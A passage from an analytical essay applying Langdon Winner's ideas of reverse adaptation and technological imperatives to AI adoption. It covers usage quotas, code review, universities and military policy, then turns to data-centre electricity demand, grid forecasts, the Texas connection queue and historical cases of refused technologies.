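In July, headquarters cut the target to 100 after staff complained about the time it took. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as an order and others as a suggestion, so they switched at different times, and 15 kept the old target until at least December. This allowed Gong and colleagues to compare branches that had switched with those that had not. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

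The sales figure is the least certain because it covers only about 500 people in eight branches. Gong and colleagues also cannot tell whether salespeople sold more because they wasted less time or because they used the assistant better. Even so, the company had changed its measure but not its goal, which was still to sell medical devices, and anyone could compare the number of queries with the number of sales.

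Token counts have a similar weakness even when nobody is cheating. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks. When an engineer's token use doubled, the number of commits (saved sets of changes to a program) rose by only about 10%. In weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users consumed at least 39 times as many tokens as light users. The extra tokens were not necessarily wasted, since staff in technical jobs also used AI for research, analysis and planning. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that token use shows how much engineers work through AI, and that companies should use it at most to track costs.

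### More code, but few more users

Some companies set targets for output instead. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He would measure this by pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging them into a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers.

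By April 2026, the average among the 564 developers active for at least three months had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this rise was due to AI, and the researchers' preferred estimate of its effect is 1.46 times, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They also checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

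People were checking much less of the code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. There was no sudden collapse in quality, since the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85% and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed roughly flat.

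This is a more interesting candidate for reverse adaptation than the target itself. Code review is meant both to catch mistakes and to teach colleagues how the program works. If the company still wants people to understand its code, it is now getting less of what it wants. But if its managers have decided that an AI's approval is good enough, they have changed their standard to fit the amount of code that AI can write. They might also have good reason to think that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know what managers said about review before they were short of reviewers.

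Much of the extra code that AI helps to write also never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who adopted all the available kinds of AI coding tool made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App stores gained new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. MIT Sloan adds that downloads and user reviews did not rise to match the new apps.

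Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks, since people still have to check code and prepare it for release. They estimate how easily AI's output can stand in for human work at each stage, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means not very easily. Suppose that code and review matter equally at one stage and that both start at 1. The same elasticity then gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

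Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code, with no more reviewing, would raise it by only 26%.

A manager who counts commits will think AI has transformed the business, even though a count of users might show no change. The manager has not changed the goal, but has picked a measure that makes the tool look better. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the new apps were poor or people had not found them yet. They also left out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits may be larger.

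The best-known figures for companies in general come from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at large companies said their employer was scaling up AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps), up from 27% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 37% credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same share as before, but 60% expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the next year. These figures are based on respondents' impressions, and McKinsey sells advice about AI. The steady profit figure could also hide larger gains at companies that were already benefiting, although the share reporting a big effect on profit had not grown either.

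### The productivity J-curve

Spending more on something that has not yet raised profits may be ordinary investment, even if it looks like reverse adaptation. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson made this argument about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from such a technology, a company has to train its staff, reorganise their work and often invent new products. This takes time and money, but statistics mostly do not count the results as assets.

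Suppose a company has 100 employees, and 20 of them spend a year reorganising the work around a new technology.

| | Employees making goods | Employees reorganising | Goods made | Goods per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| During | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.8 |
| After | 100 | 0 | 130 | 1.3 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% in the middle year, although the 20 employees are building something valuable. Afterwards it rises above its old level, and the gain seems to have required no investment because nobody counted the work that produced it. A graph of measured productivity over these years looks like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher if official statistics had counted such hidden investments in computers and software.

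Some of the evidence on AI fits this well. At the company with the doubling target, the estimated effect of AI rose from 1.51 times after three months of use to 1.99 times after nine, a rise that He and colleagues compare with the slow payoff from computers in the 1970s to 1990s. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of respondents who reported a large effect on profit said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its work, compared with a quarter of the rest. But this is only a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to afford a redesign.

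An organisation can redesign work around a machine without changing its goals. Factory owners rearranged their buildings to suit electric motors, but they still wanted to make the same goods more cheaply. Winner's concept of reverse adaptation would have applied only if they had begun to want different goods, or to judge the factory by how much electricity it used.

The trouble with the J-curve is that it can excuse almost any disappointing result for years. Three kinds of evidence would help to separate it from reverse adaptation:

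- What the money buys. Investment in training and reorganisation might pay off later. A company that only buys tokens and sets quotas is not building much that could pay off.
- Results by length of use. If the J-curve is right, organisations that adopted AI early and reorganised should pull ahead of similar ones that started later, in profits or service and not just in code.
- What managers do when AI fails a test they set in advance. Suppose a company writes down that it expects faster repairs within two years, and repairs do not get faster. If it then cuts back or tries something else, its goal has survived. If it carries on and starts to describe the number of AI users as the achievement, the goal has changed.

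Most of the companies that dropped their leaderboards do well on the third test. The medical-device company's result is less clear, because headquarters lowered its target without looking at the queries or at sales. If managers there learned that the lower target had raised sales and still went back to the higher one, that would be strong evidence for Winner's account.

### Universities

Companies can measure their success by at least one thing that does not depend on AI, which is profit. Universities have no measure that simple, and they also have a reason to change what they teach when the world changes.

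In June 2025 Ohio State University announced that every undergraduate, starting with the class of 2029, would learn to use AI in their own subject. It said it would build this "AI fluency" into the whole undergraduate curriculum, with the aim that graduates would be "bilingual" in their field and in applying AI to it. So the university's idea of an educated historian now includes knowing something about AI.

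This is a change of goal, but the university may have made it for good reasons. Universities began to teach computing to students of other subjects for similar reasons, and few people now regret it. Ohio State's leaders also justified the plan as preparation for the jobs students would apply for, which is an older goal. The plan would be a clear case of reverse adaptation if departments dropped parts of a subject because AI was no use for them, or if the university kept the requirement after finding that it did not help graduates do better work.

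The University of Sydney changed its assessment methods to protect an existing aim. It worried that a degree would no longer prove a student could do anything, so in 2025 it began to divide assessments into two kinds. In "secure" ones, such as supervised exams, staff control whether students may use AI, so they can check what each student knows. In "open" ones, students may use AI and teachers help them use it well.

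Even so, Sydney gave up treating an essay written at home as evidence that a student could write one alone, because it accepted that it could no longer enforce unaided work there. If supervised exams cannot test long, independent writing, Sydney may certify less of it, much as the College Board's computer-marked tests did.

Research on learning supports Sydney's distinction between doing a task and learning from it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where no one had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In a Harvard physics course, Gregory Kestin and colleagues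 (2025) found that students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. These differences give a school reason to prefer some AI tools to others if it wants pupils to learn, but not if it only wants them to use AI.

### Government departments

Public bodies can also judge AI by a goal they already had. In late 2024 the British Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to about 1,000 staff for three months. Its evaluation found that most users were satisfied and that they saved time on some written work, but it found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive. The trial was short and might have missed a later gain.

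The American military has gone much further towards making adoption itself the objective. In a January 2026 strategy, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wanted it to be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The department could meet that deadline even if a new model did the work worse than the old one.

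Hegseth presented AI as a way to win wars, so winning wars is still the stated goal. Adopting new models quickly could matter a great deal if one were much better at, say, finding weaknesses in an enemy's computers. But unlike a company, which can check its sales every month, an army may wait years for a war that tests its equipment. Until then, officials can easily report how many people use AI and how quickly they got it. They could learn more from exercises in which only some units have the new model, if they agreed beforehand to withdraw a model that did not help.

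## What is a technological imperative, and can it be refused?

To use a new AI model within 30 days of its release, the American military will need computers that can run it, staff who can test it, and secure networks to carry its answers. Officials may not want these things for their own sake, but they have to provide them because they have chosen the model. Winner calls this kind of demand a technological imperative. In his definition, "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." He adds that this involves no occult force, only that certain things have to happen before a device will work.

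Winner divides these conditions into two kinds. Instrumental requirements are what a device needs to function at all, including other machines, trained people and an organisation to run it. Economic requirements are the resources it uses, such as energy, materials, labour and information. A new technology can create a shortage of something nobody had thought of as a resource. Hearts, for example, became scarce only when surgeons learned to transplant them. Winner admits that the two kinds of requirement are sometimes hard to tell apart.

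The imperative has a conditional form:

If you want X, and you have chosen M as the means to X, you must supply everything M needs.

Kant called commands like this hypothetical, because they bind only people who want the end they serve. A woman who drives to work has to buy petrol, but she could take a train or look for a job nearer home. She can't keep driving without buying petrol, because the car would stop running.

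Winner concedes that any serious decision, such as having a child, brings obligations of this sort. But he thinks the requirements of technologies are more extensive, and that people often discover them only after they have chosen.

### From cotton to railways

Winner quotes the historian David Landes, who traced a long series of such requirements in the industrial revolution. Textile machines needed power, so mill owners bought steam engines and coal. The engines and machines contained a lot of iron, and making iron took more coal. Steam also made factory cities possible, and these used iron in their mills, water pipes and sewers. Coal, iron and cloth had to be transported, so investors built railways and steamships, which used more iron and fuel and opened new markets for cloth.

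Some of these links are looser than others. A spinning machine needs power, but many early mills got it from water wheels. Landes attributes the railway partly to a new opportunity, which is weaker than a requirement. Winner's formula therefore explains why the steam engine led to coal mining better than it explains why anyone built a railway.

Requirements would not make an economy grow for ever by themselves either. Suppose that a tonne of iron takes 5 tonnes of coal to make, and that mining 100 tonnes of coal wears out 4 tonnes of iron. An order for 100 tonnes of iron creates a need for 500 tonnes of coal, which creates a need for 20 more tonnes of iron, then 4, then 0.8. In total,

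iron = 100 ÷ (1 − 5 × 0.04) = 125 tonnes

and the coal comes to 625 tonnes. Each round is a fifth of the one before, so the process soon settles down. Landes describes "ever widening circles", but for the circles to widen, people must keep buying more cloth or finding new uses for iron.

### When a need becomes a duty

Once people depend on a system to stay alive or comfortable, they begin to treat its requirements as moral ones. Winner says they then use the imperative to tell the rational from the irrational and the sane from the mad. In his example, people who use electricity for many of the basic activities of life must have everything needed to supply it, including "as many power plants as are necessary" to meet the demand. Winner is describing this reasoning, not recommending it, and later in the book he puts the word "need" in quotation marks when he discusses electricity.

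Winner (1986) returns to this reasoning in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay he first published in 1980. He complains that anyone who appeals to liberty or justice inside a large technical system is likely to be told that this is no way to run a railroad. According to the blog Cyborgology, Japan's economics minister called giving up nuclear power "idealistic but very unrealistic" after the Fukushima accident in 2011, although the country later went almost two years without running a reactor.

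The argument from survival is easy to apply too broadly. A hospital needs electricity, but that does not show that a city needs another power station, which might mostly supply air conditioning for offices in summer.

People may also meet a technology's requirements before they have the technology. Winner cites the economist W. W. Rostow, who thought people in poorer countries would have to loosen their family ties and learn to judge one another by how well they did specialised jobs. Governments would study countries that had already industrialised and try to create the same conditions at home. Winner says that in a sense the effects then come before the cause, and compares this to buying a ticket in advance.

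The puzzle disappears if the cause is an expectation. Officials imagine a future economy and reorganise the present one to suit it. But they can be wrong, and then a country may have broken up its villages for an industry that never develops.

### Does "can" imply "will"?

Other writers use "technological imperative" for a much stronger claim, that people will sooner or later do whatever they can do with technology. That claim leaves little room for choice, whereas Winner's imperative applies after someone has chosen a technology.

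Hasan Ozbekhan and Dennis Gabor are often associated with the technological imperative, though neither was a simple fatalist. Ozbekhan, a planner at the System Development Corporation in California, gave *The triumph of technology* (1967) the subtitle "'can' implies 'ought'". This reverses the philosophers' maxim that "ought" implies "can", i.e. that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. He was describing a civilisation that sees technology as triumphant, and he treated the matter as a problem of normative planning, which means deciding what a society should aim for as well as how to get there. Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, often gets credit for the blunter law that what can be made will be made. But according to *Inventing the Future* (1971), an article about his book of the same name, he thought people were largely free to choose how they shape their surroundings.

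"Ought" and "will" are different claims. The first is about what people feel obliged to do, and Winner gives an example. In 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, told a security hearing how his view of the hydrogen bomb had changed. The 1949 programme had seemed to him technically doubtful, and he thought one could argue against wanting the bomb at all. By 1951 there was a design so "technically sweet" that he felt one had to at least make the thing. Rivalry with the Soviet Union also put pressure on the Americans, but Oppenheimer's own explanation was that he had seen how to build the bomb.

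The usual evidence for "will" is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both had a telephone in 1876, and the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber concluded that someone was going to invent it around then whatever either man did. But a list of inventions leaves out everything people decided not to invent. Winner mentions in a note that he had met scientists who said they stopped work because they feared its military uses. Such decisions rarely leave a record, so nobody knows how common they are.

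### Technologies that people refused

Some refusals happened in public. In 1963 President Kennedy announced a programme to build an American supersonic airliner, with the government paying most of the development costs, and Boeing later won the contract. Opponents objected to the expense, the noise around airports, the sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding, and Boeing gave up the project. Winner uses the airliner as an example of a technology where the basic choice is yes or no.

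Britain and France built Concorde anyway, and it carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. Someone who holds the stronger claim could therefore say that what could be done was done, but this reduces the claim to a prediction that somebody, somewhere, will eventually do whatever can be done. Such a prediction gives Congress no basis for deciding whether Americans must build the aeroplane, and if it has no time limit, no refusal can count against it.

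A better objection is that the airliner would probably have lost money, so turning it down took little restraint. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looks for harder cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In these cases, someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group has investigated three cases so far.

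One technology that people have held back is geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Yet climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. Another is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and AI Impacts estimates that American safety rules made it about ten times as expensive to build. The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route.

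AI Impacts thinks technologies were refused largely because of social norms, especially where regulators enforced them. Officials are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they have good reason to say no. Refusal can also build on itself, the reverse of the process Landes describes. When countries stopped ordering reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper, and the high price became another reason not to order any.

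The biggest doubt about these cases is who was really tempted. A month's head start would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have sold many more doses. The cases also differ in how complete the refusal was. France went on building reactors after Italy stopped. The taboo on geoengineering research weakened in 2006, when the editor of a leading climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

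AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists a more complete refusal among the candidates the group has not yet investigated. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried using nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The Americans gave up in the 1970s and the Soviets in 1988, after more than a hundred explosions, and nobody has resumed. Both countries had shown that it could be done, so feasibility was not enough to keep the technology in use.

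### Required, or only compatible?

In the 1980 essay, Winner asks whether choosing a technology can also commit people to a political arrangement. He separates technologies that require a certain arrangement from those that are only "strongly compatible" with one. The first group includes the atom bomb, which he says is so lethal that any country that has one, democracy or dictatorship, must put it under a rigid chain of command. Solar power belongs in the second. Its supporters argued that small, scattered panels suit local self-government, but not that solar power would fail without self-government.

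Winner also asks whether the arrangement is inside the technical system or outside it. Friedrich Engels's claim that a cotton mill requires obedience from its workers is about life inside the mill. The claim about solar power concerns the surrounding society.

These distinctions affect when people can refuse. People can adopt a flexible technology and still argue about its design, but if a technology really does require a political arrangement, Winner says, adopting it means accepting that arrangement. People can easily mistake a familiar arrangement for a necessary one. The historian Alfred Chandler showed that large managerial hierarchies could run the American railways and small family firms could not. Winner points out that this leaves open whether worker-managed organisations could have run them too.

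Winner's most worrying example is plutonium, which power stations can recycle as fuel and thieves could turn into a bomb. He cites the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who predicted in 1975 that once recycling began, governments would find the case for overriding civil liberties compelling. Presidents Ford and Carter halted commercial recycling in the United States in 1976 and 1977, mainly to discourage other countries from making weapons, so the prediction was not tested there. France has used recycled plutonium in its reactors since 1987. It moves the material under armed guard but has not imposed martial law. Recycling therefore seems to require strict security around the plutonium itself, but in France it has not led to the wider loss of freedom that Ayres feared.

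### How many power stations are necessary?

Winner's example of electricity provides a test of his own, weaker claim. Large coal and nuclear plants take many years to license and build, so in the 1970s utilities had to order them long before anyone could use the power. They built to meet a forecast, as utilities planning for AI data centres do now.

In the late 1970s, American utilities greatly overestimated how fast electricity demand would grow. In 1977 they expected growth of 5.7% a year over the following decade, according to industry surveys reproduced in Hudson's *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1993). They lowered the forecast every year until 1987, when it was about 2%. *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, from the American government laboratory NREL, reports that forecasters in the late 1970s expected growth of about 6% a year,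 but demand in the 1980s grew at about half that rate.

The difference compounds over time. At 6% a year, demand rises by 79% in ten years, and at 3% it rises by 34%. If a utility had 100 equal power stations in full use and believed the higher forecast, it would have built 79 more but needed only 34 of them.

NREL attributes the slowdown to recession, more efficient appliances and buildings, and factories that generated their own power. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* suggests that forecasters may also have underestimated how far customers would cut back when prices rose. That counts against treating the need for electricity as fixed, because new plants can push up bills, and higher bills reduce the demand that the plants were meant to serve. Customers also wanted warm rooms rather than electricity itself, and insulation could provide some of that warmth.

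At the time, a report from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, observed that nobody could justify extra capacity unless demand was going to rise, and that controversy was growing over the demand forecasts in utilities' applications for new plants.

The most expensive mistake was in the Pacific Northwest, where a group of public utilities called the Washington Public Power Supply System set out to build five nuclear reactors. In 1976 the federal agency that supplied much of the region's electricity warned that it could not promise to meet local utilities' growing demand after mid-1983. Many of those utilities agreed to pay for the fourth and fifth reactors. Seattle's city council looked at the forecasts and voted that year to stay out of both and rely on conservation instead.

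By 1981 the estimated cost of all five reactors had reached nearly $24 billion, several times the original figure, and demand was falling short of the forecasts. The Supply System abandoned the fourth and fifth in January 1982. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that local public utilities had lacked the authority to sign the contracts, and the next month the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. Only one of the five reactors ever produced electricity. The region did not run short of power in the years that followed, and it had a surplus for much of the 1980s.

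Winner's conditional still holds, since people who want electric light need some way of generating electricity. But he also writes that a society under an imperative is "literally forced along paths" it did not choose, and Seattle was not forced in this way. The phrase "as many power plants as are necessary" doesn't specify a number, so the utilities supplied one based on guesses about prices, economic growth and how much electricity people could save. Seattle refused early, before committing to the two reactors. Refusing late cost far more, because bondholders lost much of their money and the region's customers went on paying for two of the other unfinished reactors.

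Forecasts can also be too low. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* checked the industry's forecasts of summer peak demand from 1983 onwards and found that they underestimated growth every time. Hudson thinks many utilities by then had reason to guess low, because a high forecast might oblige them to start building large plants again.

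## Does AI force the building of power plants and chip factories?

In the 1970s, American utilities had to forecast how much electricity millions of households and factories would use. Now much of the uncertainty in these forecasts comes from a few companies, any of which can add as much demand as a city by planning one data centre, or remove that demand by cancelling the project.

### What one gigawatt needs

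Five AI data centres with at least one gigawatt (GW) of power were due to open in 2026, each for a different company, according to Quartz (2026). A gigawatt running for all 8,760 hours of the year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), but no data centre runs flat out all the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, models a site whose computers can draw 1 GW. It assumes that they average 71% of that, and that cooling and other overheads add 14%:

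1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 TWh a year

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of computers, including $30 billion for chips and other hardware. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them in use. This memory is scarce, and in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

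Electricity reaches the site at a high voltage, which transformers have to lower. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024 buyers were waiting two to five years for a transformer, compared with less than a year in 2020. Some utilities were taking as long as seven to ten years to connect a large customer. A company that cannot wait may burn gas on site, but orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so turbines are hard to get too. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, so a 1 GW site could need as much as 1.7 GW of turbines.

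Other needs follow from the way AI computers work. Their power demand can swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second, so operators install batteries to smooth it. The chips get very hot, and many sites use water to cool them. Google used 10.9 billion gallons in 2025, which Willison calculates is about as much as 40 golf courses use in California's Coachella Valley. A developer in Texas also needs state permits for air pollution from its turbines and for stormwater runoff from the building site.

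Nobody can run the chips without power and cooling, so Winner's conditional holds here. The costs help explain why companies feel such pressure to provide both. Transformers make up only about 5% of a site's cost, and generators and turbines about 6%, according to Bernstein estimates in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. But a company that has bought $30 billion of hardware can't use it until the power arrives, so it will pay a lot to get a transformer sooner.

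Electricity is a small part of the model site's costs. At Epoch's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the site would spend about $590 million a year on it, or 7% of its total annual cost of $8.5 billion. Doubling the price would raise the total by only 7%. Higher prices helped to slow the growth in demand for electricity after the 1970s, but they would probably discourage AI companies much less.

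### Does a shortage force anyone to build a factory?

When suppliers can't provide what a new data centre needs, its owner has to wait or build less. A shortage of memory gives manufacturers a reason to build factories, but they may decide against it because a factory takes years to build and they lost a great deal of money in the glut of 2023. They can also switch some of their production from ordinary memory to the kind AI chips use, which leaves less for phones and laptops.

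Governments have had reasons other than AI to pay for chip factories. The CHIPS Act, which set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing in the United States, became law in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its supporters worried about shortages during the pandemic and about dependence on Taiwan. AI has since made such factories more valuable.

### From one site to a forecast

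The world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, as Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports. They used 485 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects about 950 TWh in 2030. The expected increase equals the output of about 53 one-gigawatt power stations running all year.

The IEA has hardly changed this projection since 2025, although spending has risen sharply. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that four of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. The IEA explains that equipment shortages make much faster growth before 2030 less likely. Money may also become scarce. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that five large companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations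 that autumn. They will therefore depend more on lenders, who can refuse to finance them.

If recent growth continues, the figure could be much higher. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch overview, that American AI data centres could then need 100 GW by 2030. At that level all year, they would use 876 TWh, nearly as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use. The IEA's lower figure seems the better guide to the next few years because it allows for what suppliers can deliver. Both forecasts are estimates of how much AI companies will choose to buy and be able to buy.

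### The queue in Texas

By August 2026, large customers had asked to connect 474 GW to the main Texas grid, and about 90% of this was for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The grid's record demand, set that July, was 91 GW (Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). If every one of those data centres ran all year at the power it requested, together they would use

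474 GW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 3,700 TWh

That is nearly eight times what all the world's data centres used in 2025, so most of these projects can't be built in the near future. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*).

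Duplicate requests are one reason for the huge total. A developer who doesn't know which site will get power first has reason to apply for several. Suppose three developers hope to rent a 1 GW data centre to the same AI company, and each applies at four sites. The queue grows by 12 GW, though only 1 GW will be built. A 2025 Texas law makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, prove that they control the site, and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. Even for real projects, owners often ask for a bigger connection than they need and then take years to fill the building with computers.

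Utilities have a financial reason to take high forecasts seriously. In much of the United States, regulators let a private utility charge enough to cover its costs and earn a return on what its shareholders have invested. If regulators allow a 10% return and shareholders put $1 billion into a power station, the shareholders earn $100 million a year. They may earn nothing when the utility persuades customers to use less electricity at busy times. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this kind of regulation can lead a company to invest too much. The incentive is weaker where regulators refuse to let utilities charge for plants nobody needs. In Texas it applies mainly to the owners of the power lines, since most power stations there belong to competing companies with no guaranteed return.

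Forecasts of demand from data centres can raise customers' electricity bills before the data centres exist. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some observers blame the regional grid operator's forecasts more than actual use. They point out that Texas also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices, and its prices rose much less.

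### The computer boom that did not need more coal

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* titled "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". They estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and that all computing used 13%. They wrote that it was reasonable to expect half the grid to be powering the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article with the dispute that followed.

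The estimate depended on how much electricity a computer uses. Huber and Mills assumed 1,000 watts for a typical PC and its accessories, and said that 12 hours a week online came to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The correct total at 1,000 watts is 624 kilowatt-hours. Jonathan Koomey of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replied that a PC and monitor used 150 to 200 watts when measured. At 200 watts, 12 hours a week comes to about 125 kilowatt-hours a year.

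Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, estimated that all office, telecoms and network equipment used about 3% of American electricity. He added that electricity sales had grown more slowly since 1995, when the internet was taking off. By 2010 data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to a presentation from NASEO, the association of state energy officials.

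The article was based on a study Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal suppliers' association. In 2000 he told Congress that the only sensible energy policy for a digital economy was to ensure an expanding supply of electricity. This is the argument from necessity that Winner described, and Mills based it on a wrong estimate of how much electricity computers were already using.

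The 1999 forecast failed, but that does not show that today's forecasts are wrong. Koomey could disprove Mills's figures with measurements, whereas the IEA estimates that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. People are now more likely to exaggerate how many data centres will be built than how much electricity the existing ones use.

### Will efficiency solve the problem?

The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least 90% a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, little more than half of what Epoch's one model site uses. But people are also asking AI to make videos and carry out long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. If the energy per task falls to a tenth while people run twenty times as many tasks, total use doubles.

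Some people call this a rebound, or the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons. He argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power cheaper. Efficiency causes a rebound only if people use more because each use costs less. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, reject this explanation for AI. They think demand is outrunning efficiency because a new technology is spreading quickly, and that it would be spreading quickly even if each use had not become cheaper.

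They may be right about office workers trying a chatbot for the first time. But they also write that AI researchers have often used efficiency gains to train bigger models, which looks very much like a rebound. To measure the rebound, a researcher would need to know how much more AI people use when its price falls and nothing else changes.

Efficiency has held down demand for electricity before. Koomey and Masanet report that data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. Companies then paid much more attention to efficiency, and electricity use grew little from 2010 to 2018, though demand for computing kept rising. AI developers could also use efficiency gains to lower their bills instead of building larger models. Competition gives them a reason to build larger models, but the technology doesn't require it.

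### Flexible load

A power grid has to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year, so much of its equipment stands idle the rest of the time. Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW, and demand exceeds 90 GW for only a few hours each summer. The grid could serve a new 10 GW customer without a new power station if that customer used less during those hours.

Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated how much extra demand American grids could handle on these terms. They studied 22 grid areas that serve 95% of the country's peak demand. The table shows a few of their results, with the lost electricity converted into hours of complete shutdown.

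| Share of its yearly electricity the new customer gives up | Equivalent hours of shutdown | Extra demand, 22 areas | Extra demand, main Texas grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 GW | 6.5 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 GW | 10 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 126 GW | 14.7 GW |

The cuts would be short, averaging 1.7 hours in the 0.25% case, and in nearly 90% of the affected hours the new customers could keep at least half their power. For Epoch's model site, 0.25% of a year's costs is about $21 million, far less than the $3.5 billion Epoch has estimated for a gas plant big enough to run a 1 GW data centre (Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*). The inconvenience to users may matter more than the money, especially if an AI service slows for everyone on a hot working afternoon.

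The 76 GW exceeds the 65 GW of data-centre growth that Norris and colleagues used as a high forecast to 2029. However, they left out the limits of power lines, which may not be able to carry the spare electricity to where companies want to build. They also warn that the country would still need some new plants and lines. In Texas, the 10 GW available at 0.5% is only about 2% of what data centres have requested, so flexibility will help much more if most of those requests are dropped.

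Some companies and grid operators have begun using the idea. Google has agreed with two utilities to reduce its data centres' demand when the grid is under strain, according to Duke's Nicholas Institute. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, has approved a plan that lets data centres connect faster if they accept early cuts to their power or bring their own new generation, Latitude Media reports. These arrangements weaken the claim that every gigawatt of computers requires another gigawatt of power stations.

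### Governments that treat demand as necessity

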